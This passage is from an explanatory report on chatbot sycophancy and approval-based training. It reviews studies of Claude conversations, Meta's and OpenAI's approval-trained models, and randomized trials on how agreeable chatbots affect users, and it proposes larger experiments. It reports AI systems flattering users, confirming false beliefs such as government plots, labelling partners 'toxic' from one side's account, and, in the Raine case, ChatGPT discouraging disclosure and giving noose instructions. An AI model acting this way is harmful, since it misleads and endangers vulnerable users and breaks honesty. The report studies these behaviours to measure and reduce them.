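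An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that the researchers did not have to read private chats. It rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in 0.076% of them, for example when Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a government plot. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Claude did not often make things up. More often, people asked it to confirm something they already believed, and it did.

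The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the automated ratings were within one level on a four-level scale. That is good agreement, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe would be false alarms. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of relevant conversations.

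The results on approval come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and in every subject area. If users had noticed and disliked such behaviour, they should have rated these conversations lower.

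A critic of approval training would expect this correlation, but it doesn't show that the replies caused the higher ratings. People who confide in Claude for hours may already like it more and rate everything generously. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. To test for causation, Anthropic would have to randomize the replies.

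Ratings were much lower than average in flagged conversations where people had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then felt that it "wasn't me". Ratings were higher than average when people had apparently adopted a false belief with Claude's help. Ratings can therefore reflect a harm, but only if the person recognizes it before rating the conversation. Most people with false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down.

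#### Does this carry over into training?

Users' approval affects a model only if a company trains on it, and most companies combine it with other judgments. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best reply from increasingly large samples. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew.

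They did not become much more or less common. Users apparently liked such replies. The reward model did not seem to favour them, but it did not penalise them either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result offers some reassurance that a company can train on human preferences without strongly encouraging this behaviour, provided it also rewards things other than approval.

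### From flattering replies to harmed people

Meta's experiment is evidence that training on approval changes how a model behaves, and OpenAI's update is less clear evidence of the same thing. Showing that such models harm people is much harder, because a researcher has to know how the same people would have done with a less flattering chatbot.

Transcripts contain a few direct signs of harm. In Sharma and colleagues' main sample of Claude conversations, 0.048% showed signs that a person had adopted a false belief and 0.018% showed signs that someone had taken a step they regretted. People in the second group had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But some of these people would have believed the same things or sent an equally bad message without Claude.

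The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment also rose during 2025, especially from about June, shortly after Anthropic released new models. However, the rise was gradual, and people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems or to rate such conversations. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model.

The most serious reports concern ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the deaths they describe is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had been discussing suicide with the chatbot. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose.

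Conversations like Raine's are strong evidence of dangerous model behaviour and make it plausible that the model contributed to what happened, but they cannot establish how often this happens. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and some would have had a crisis in those months regardless of what it said. People in distress may also talk to chatbots more, which would make crises and long conversations correlated even if neither caused the other. According to the Journal, OpenAI and others say it remains unclear how large a causal role AI plays, while some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen such crises by telling vulnerable people what they want to hear.

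Comparing crises before and after the April update would not settle the matter. HH was widely available for only about four days, and the version that replaced it was also sycophantic. Several of the worst cases began before HH was released. Raine started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died in April, so investigating only HH would miss much of the period that worries critics. The published accounts also do not link any of these crises to the thumbs-up reward in particular, rather than to ChatGPT's memory, its behaviour in very long conversations or its earlier training on preferences.

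Even less is known about how the chats affect people outside them. When Claude encouraged false beliefs, they were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations about relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on one side's account, and users decided to end the relationship because of its judgment. Some of those decisions may have been right. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they could not follow the users afterwards, and they had no information from the partners.

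## What experiments on chatbot users have measured

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots and asked them about more than their opinions of the chatbot. After one conversation, people with an agreeable chatbot feel more certain that they are right, and this effect is large compared with those in the feed experiments. After three or four weeks, effects on general wellbeing are close to zero, though some measures of loneliness and social satisfaction have changed. Most teams instructed their chatbots to be agreeable, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on approval signals.

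### One conversation about a quarrel

A woman who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may become less willing to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment with 801 people.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum. Readers there had judged the poster to be at fault, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how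 far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of affirmation on these ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
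| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Estimated from the intervals, the effects in the live chat were roughly 0.6 SD on feeling in the right and 0.26 SD on willingness to repair. The second effect is nearly ten times the fall in polarization that Stray and colleagues found with their alternative feeds, though Cheng's team measured immediately and Stray's after months. Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly affected either outcome.

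People also rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. An A/B test that recorded only approval would therefore have favoured the version that left people less willing to reconcile.

Most of these outcomes are intentions rather than behaviour. The closest measure of behaviour is an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had the affirming version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had the other version. The letters are still an imperfect measure, because writing an apology for a researcher is easier than apologising to the person directly.

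#### Compared with what?

The comparison chatbot was instructed to be critical, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Suppose people who had talked to no one would have rated their willingness at 4.5, the affirming chatbot lowered it to 4.4 and the critical one raised it to 4.9. The difference would be 0.5, about what the live experiment found, but flattery would account for only a fifth of it.

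Some evidence supports this reading. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's team asked different questions, so both results can be right.

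The affirming chatbot in the live experiment, however, endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Across 11 such models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. So the experiment is a fair guide to how a typical chatbot of the time affected users compared with a critical one, but not compared with no chatbot.

Being less willing to apologise is also not always harmful, since some people are in the right. The team selected conflicts that resembled those in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster, but nobody heard the other side of the 800 real conflicts.

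### Political opinions

An experiment can separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from the effect of its criticism if one group discusses an unrelated topic with it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The first had four groups, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate people's views, instructed to question them, or given no instructions. The fourth talked to it about cats and dogs.

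Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning chatbots did the opposite. The validating chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. People regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

The chatbot without instructions is most like a real product. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The first experiment had about 270 people per group. If opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.8, its minimum detectable effect was about 0.14 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of ordinary chatbots.

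The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which sycophantic chatbots usually combine. Some versions gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts changed opinions most, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. If thumbs-up ratings follow enjoyment, training on them might add more praise than one-sided facts, in which case it would affect opinions less than these experiments suggest. But an enjoyable chatbot can still be one-sided, and removing its praise would not fix that.

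### Three weeks of agreement

People who use a chatbot for advice usually go back to it. In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used GPT-4o, which tends to agree with people by default, so the team had a second model remove affirming language from the neutral version's replies.

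People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend significantly less time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot also came close to matching friends and family as a preferred source of advice.

The team suggests that people judged their friends against a chatbot that understood them without effort. The gap between how well they felt understood by people and by the chatbot was 0.56 points with the neutral version and 0.13 with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomize the gap, so part of that link could come from people whose friendships were going badly for other reasons.

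Several other results were null. The estimate for intellectual humility was 0.01 SD, and its p-value implies an interval of about 0.11 SD either side. The estimate for feeling understood by other people was −0.08 SD, with an interval from about −0.23 to 0.07. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on humility, but it does not rule out a harm to relationships as large as the harm it found to satisfaction.

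The satisfaction result needs to be replicated. The team had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and with about 340 people per group, a simple comparison has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.21 SD, so the estimate may well be too high. The no-chatbot group filled in only the first and last surveys, so it provides no comparison for the satisfaction question, which was asked in between.

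### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial of loneliness and dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

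After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The engaging voice, though designed to be emotionally appealing, did not produce worse outcomes. People given personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely.

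Adjusting for time spent chatting makes the comparison between voice and text less reliable than the random assignment suggests. People assigned to text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. Text users who chatted for six minutes a day were therefore unusually keen compared with voice users who chatted for the same time. If keen users tend to become lonelier for some other reason, the adjustment makes text look worse than it is.

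#### Heavy use and loneliness

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. Fang's team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for events during the trial. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, even if the chatting does him no harm.

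The trial also could not show how using ChatGPT affected people overall, because it had no group that went without a chatbot. Across the groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

Longer studies also have difficulty establishing cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the role-playing service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. But participants chose how much to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey.

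### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, helped run a trial of chatbots with different degrees of friendliness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking one was cold and formal.

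The team made these versions with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to its internal calculations. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text and $v$ is the vector, the altered version uses

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The trial used values of $\lambda$ from −1 to +1, where zero leaves the model unchanged. By the team's measure, the median model released in 2025 behaved like the trial's model with $\lambda$ set to about 0.28.

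In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. A company that collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated the later gap almost threefold. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular, and people did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

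Attachment grew even as the appeal faded. Across the month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. At the end of the month, they were also nearly 6 points more interested in having AI companions in future.

#### How much attachment?

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it. That share is hard to interpret because 41% of all participants liked it less and 68% became sadder to leave, so 28% would fit both descriptions if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomized groups is more useful, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

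To avoid relying only on what people said, the team let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot when the study ended, and about 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately friendly versions but was also raised for the coldest, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly overall. People may say goodbye out of fondness, politeness or a wish to end things properly.

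#### A fairly precise null on wellbeing

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connections, was an improvement of 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10). At least on these broader measures, the intervals exclude an average harm as large as the one Ibrahim's team found for social satisfaction. They do not exclude serious harm to a few people.

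The topic mattered slightly more than the friendliness. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month 0.06 SD worse in emotional health than those assigned to political ones. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the political ones may have done good. Results from a second group of 1,506 people, who talked to the chatbot only once, suggest that the political conversations did good, but the team recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

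In another trial from the institute, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the team asked them after two weeks, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversation. People may exaggerate how closely they follow advice, but even half the 75% rate would mean that chatbots considerably influence how users treat other people.

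### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. This experiment could show what life is like without a chatbot, which a comparison of two chatbots cannot. A browser extension blocked 36 services and detected messages that people sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

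Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). That group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. There was no significant effect on emotional state, broader wellbeing or time spent working.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. In written answers, about 8% of the two-week group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. If such requests explain the fall in loneliness, a blunter chatbot that was equally good at practical tasks would leave its users just as lonely. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of having a chatbot at all, much as deactivating Facebook measures the effect of more than how it ranks posts.

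The loneliness result is fairly uncertain. Its p-value implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.13 SD, so if the true effect were 0.10 SD, an experiment like this would fail to detect it two times in five. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the last survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the measured difference is too large. Zhao and colleagues found similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

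The trial also did not measure spillover effects on other people. When someone asks a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT, the colleague gets a conversation but is also interrupted. If everyone gave up AI, people would both ask for help and be asked for it more often, and the trial cannot show whether they would welcome the extra requests.

### The case for agreeable chatbots

Support and reassurance have value even when they change nothing else. In a single-conversation experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated a sycophantic chatbot 0.54 SD higher than a neutral one for emotional support, and no lower for information. Another group tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Their main reasons were that they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk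 to.

However, the comfort seems brief. In the UK trial, relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and their general emotional health did not improve.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an agreeable AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people per group, though, a simple comparison would usually detect only effects larger than about 0.4 standard deviations.

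#### Better decisions from a biased adviser

The strongest evidence against the usual fears comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Most of the decisions involved real money. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. The experiment then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one or an especially sycophantic one. Those who got a chatbot talked with it for about three minutes before choosing.

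The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 SD, although they would have moved further apart if they had simply absorbed this bias. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

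Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the arguments and take the flattery into account. For example, suppose someone is leaning towards putting all their savings into shares, and a chatbot praises the idea but mentions that shares can fall by half. If they had not considered this, they may invest less despite the praise. The especially sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

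Other work also suggests that users can resist AI influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, but the study did not track what happened to people who took the advice.

These findings are hard to apply to the quarrel between sisters, where the chatbot has only one sister's account. In an investment task, it has all the relevant facts and can pass on some that the user has missed. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about a tax estimate than about their own character. So sycophancy may do little damage when a chatbot has independent information, but more when the user is its only source.

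#### Do people want more flattery?

Whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot seems to depend on what it is compared with. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the especially sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. Those in the experiments by Cheng, Rathje and Ibrahim preferred sycophantic chatbots to neutral, critical or disagreeable ones. The UK trial fits both sets of results, since moderate friendliness did better than both coldness and gushing. Training on approval might therefore stop at a moderate level of flattery for the average user. Some users could still get more if a model learns to treat users differently, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did.

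### What the trials varied, and whom they asked

The table compares how researchers created the difference between groups and what they recorded beyond people's ratings and opinions.

| Trial | Difference between groups | How researchers created it | Duration | Closest measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming or critical | Chosen replies or altered chatbots | One reply or chat | Letters to the other person |
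| Rathje and colleagues | Validating, questioning or default | Instructions | One short chat | Choice of chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic or none | Instructions | About 3 minutes per decision | Choices with real money |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or none | Instructions and edited replies | 3 weeks | Reported time with others |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Settings and instructions | 4 weeks | Minutes of use |
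| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness, topic and memory | Steering vector | 4 weeks | Choosing to say goodbye |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or casual conversation | Topic | One chat, later follow-up | Reported following of advice |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Blocked access | 2 weeks | ChatGPT messages and reported social contact |

None of these trials compared groups whose models differed in how much they had been trained on approval. All nine groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been training on users' preferences, so comparing them would not have shown a harm common to every group. The groups in Meta's live test did differ in this way, but hearts were the only outcome measured.

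To combine the two kinds of evidence, we have to assume that training on approval makes a model sycophantic in the same way as an instruction does. The effect of training might be milder, since Han and colleagues did not report that Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, sided with users more often in quarrels. It might also be worse, because a model can learn through training to single out the users who reward flattery, whereas an instruction applies to everyone in a group.

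The results also come almost entirely from the users. No sister, partner or colleague reported whether they received an apology or whether it was any good. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the nearest exception, because some decisions determined how much money another participant received. But the published comparison measures whether two groups' choices moved closer together, not whether the recipients did better.

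#### When each person gains and the group loses

Some effects on society don't show up in individual scores. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other than the ones people wrote alone.

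A company that tested this tool by asking readers to rate each story would find only the benefit. To find the loss, it would have to compare the stories within each group with one another. Suppose ten writers working alone produce ten stories with ten different plots and an average score of 5, while ten writers using AI produce ten stories with three different plots and an average score of 6. Someone who reads one story is better off with AI, but someone who reads all ten gets only three plots.

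Likewise, the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment may or may not be an improvement. People with opposite leanings should move closer together as they learn more about a question that has a correct answer. But giving hundreds of millions of people similar advice about how to spend their lives or whether to forgive a sister could make their choices more alike without making them better. Neither a thumbs-up rate nor an average wellbeing score would show this change.

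## Designing a test that could detect society-wide effects of a chat model

Meta has already run half of the experiment that critics of approval training would want. It randomly assigned users to chatbots that differed only in how much weight their training gave to heart reactions. The other half would follow the users for a year and measure the effects on them and the people around them. No single comparison can measure all of these effects, so the study would need several, with very different sample sizes.

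### Two models that differ in one weight

The company would start from a model that has had no training on user reactions and train two copies of it. Both would get the same prompts, the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the same number of training steps. One copy, the approval model, would also get a reward for predicted approval, at the weight the company normally uses. The other, the plain model, would get no approval reward. The starting point matters because the effects of any earlier training on user reactions would carry over to both copies. OpenAI, for example, had trained GPT-4o on user preferences long before April 2025, so a plain model built from GPT-4o would have kept much of the effect of that training.

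Training is partly random, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. With one model per group, a company could precisely measure the difference between the two models' effects on people, but it couldn't tell whether approval training caused that difference. Suppose the effects of runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 0.02 on the outcome scale. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.028, even if approval training did nothing. Training four models of each kind and dividing each group's users among them would halve that to 0.014.

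The approval model might also be less helpful, as Meta's was. The researchers should not adjust for this, because a loss of helpfulness is one of the effects of training on approval.

### The question each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Individual users, assigned at random | Does the approval model change its own users while nearly everyone around them has the usual chatbot? |
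| The same users, kept on their version for a year or more | Does the effect fade, level off or keep growing? |
| New and established users, randomized separately | Does the model have a larger effect on people whom earlier chatbots have not already changed? |
| Switching to the approval model and switching away from it | Does removing approval training undo what adding it did? |
| Whole schools or workplaces | What happens when most of the people someone deals with have the same version, including to those who never use it? |
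| Regions that get the model earlier or later | Do local habits and institutions change before the last region gets it? |

Only the last two rows come close to measuring a society-wide effect. The first four are still useful because they are much more precise and would show whether individuals are affected in a way that could spread.

The company can combine the switching comparison with the long one by randomly assigning people to one of four sequences over two six-month periods: plain throughout, approval throughout, plain then approval, or approval then plain. The difference at the end between "approval then plain" and "plain throughout" is the part of the effect that persists after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues could not measure this on X because people had chosen the feed they started on.

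People who have never used a chatbot are hard to find. Someone who opens a first ChatGPT account in 2027 may have used another company's chatbot for years. Those who have never used one are becoming unusual in other ways, and even they read emails and articles that chatbots helped to write. The study could therefore estimate what happens if a company changes the weight on user approval from now on, but not what society would have been like if nobody had trained chatbots on approval.

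A regional release would reach whole communities, but it could detect only harms that appear before the last region gets the model.

### Outcomes that approval cannot stand in for

The researchers would still record thumbs-up ratings to confirm that the approval model gets more of them, but the main outcomes should be ones that could get worse while ratings improve.

One outcome the test could measure is the accuracy of users' beliefs. A few weeks after a conversation, researchers could ask users questions with checkable answers, such as whether a tax rule applied to them. If the question is about what someone else thinks or feels, that person can supply the answer. For example, a woman who quarrelled with her sister could rate how angry she thinks her sister is, and the sister could rate how angry she actually is. A flattering chatbot can make the woman more confident in her rating without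 making it more accurate.

A month later, researchers could ask both sisters whether they had spoken, whether either had apologised, and whether each was content with how things stood. The last question matters because some relationships are better ended. If half of such quarrels are normally repaired within a month, detecting a fall to 45% would require about 1,560 quarrels per group. If one user in 20 brings a quarrel to the chatbot during the study, the study would need about 31,000 users per group.

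Friends and relatives can also report changes that users do not notice in themselves, such as becoming quicker to take offence. Participants should name these people before they are assigned to a version. If asked later, a woman who had since stopped speaking to her sister would probably leave her off the list, and the study would lose the people it most needed to hear from. The friends and relatives should not know which version the participant has. Their reply rates are also informative, since a lower rate in the approval group might mean that more of those relationships had worsened.

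To measure effects on non-users, researchers need a setting where users and non-users deal with each other every day. In a workplace, for example, they could ask people who never use chatbots how colleagues treat them and whether they get help when they ask for it.

Any list of effects to measure that is drawn up in advance will miss some, and public posts can help fill the gaps. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that posts about using it for mental health support, and about becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. The rise does not establish how GPT-4o affected anyone, because people choose what to post and Reddit users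 are not typical. But a research team could have used it to decide what to ask about in its next survey.

### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

Some of the most serious feared harms are so rare that only a company could count enough cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, or 70,000 in every 100 million, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

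To make the estimates, OpenAI defined in detail the kinds of conversation it was looking for, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. A detector that catches most real cases also flags some people who are well, and with a condition this rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI notes this problem but does not report how many of the 0.07% were false alarms. It also warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

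Without a comparison group, we cannot tell from the 0.07% figure whether ChatGPT caused many of these episodes, caused none, or prevented others. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 made undesirable replies in such conversations 65% less common, but this estimate does not cover what happened to the people who read them.

As a baseline for planning an experiment, though, the number is useful. Suppose the approval model raises the weekly rate by a tenth, from $p_1 = 0.07\%$ to $p_2 = 0.077\%$. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

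$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 2.35 \text{ million}$$

With that many people, the plain group would have about 1,645 cases and the approval group about 1,810. The difference of 165 would be 2.8 times its standard error of 59. Every other trial of chatbot users described so far had at most a few thousand participants, far too few to detect this difference.

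The number depends heavily on the details:

| Change to be detected | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.35 million |
| The same, if half the flagged users are false alarms that the model does not affect | 9.2 million |
| A doubling, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.165% | 1.1 million |
| 0.7% to 0.77% | 230,000 |

The last row shows how a longer study might need fewer participants. If ten times as many people show signs at some point in a year as in any one week, the company needs only a tenth as many participants.

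Even in a large test, the measured rate could mislead because the detector relies on what people type. If the approval model makes people 10% more willing to reveal symptoms they already have, the measured rate will rise from 0.07% to 0.077% without any extra cases of illness. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions, which kept saying goodbye, might have lowered the measured rate by cutting conversations short. To rule out these distortions, researchers would need records from outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, for people who had agreed to share them. The company's own count could then serve as an early warning.

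### How many workplaces it takes

A study of whole workplaces would have far fewer people, so it should look for smaller changes in ordinary behaviour that affect many of them. Suppose 100 workplaces get the approval model and 100 get the plain one, with 100 people surveyed in each. If 2% of the variation in an outcome lies between workplaces, the formula for grouped samples multiplies the variance by

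$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.02 = 2.98$$

The 10,000 people in each arm then carry about as much information as 3,400 unrelated people, and the minimum detectable effect is

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.98}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.07 \text{ SD}$$

The study would easily detect an effect as large as the 0.20 SD fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, provided it held across the whole workplace. But if only 40 people in each workplace use the chatbot, an effect of 0.15 SD on them and none on the others averages 0.06 SD across the workplace, and the study would probably miss it. A baseline survey would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.04 SD if earlier answers correlate with later ones at 0.8, both between workplaces and within them.

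Surveying only the other 60 people, who do not use the chatbot, reduces precision only slightly. The sample falls by 40%, but surveying fewer people per group makes their answers less redundant, so the minimum detectable effect rises only from 0.068 to 0.075 SD. A study of this size could therefore measure effects on non-users nearly as well as effects on everyone. It could not measure rare crises, because at a rate of 0.07% each arm would have about seven cases a week.

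Employers and universities that buy one subscription for everybody could simplify assignment. Universities may be the better choice because students live with their friends, while employees are more likely to use a personal account to discuss something like a quarrel with a sister. The study would have to cover personal accounts too.

### What would get in the way

Some participants may agree to share their private chats with researchers, but people with the most sensitive chats will be the least likely to agree. This is another reason to rely on surveys of users and the people close to them.

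When a user moves from the approval model to the plain one, the chatbot may still draw on months of stored conversations and continue in the same tone. Keeping this memory shows what would happen if the company changed only the model. Erasing it isolates the model's effect but takes away something the user values. The company could also randomize whether the memory is erased.

If 30% of participants' chatting is on other companies' products, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the study needs about twice as many people. Participants assigned the model trained without approval signals may also find it dull and switch to a more flattering competitor. Comparing people by the version they were assigned would then correctly estimate what happens when one company stops training on approval. A rule that applied to every company could have a much larger effect, because users could not switch to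 a more flattering chatbot.

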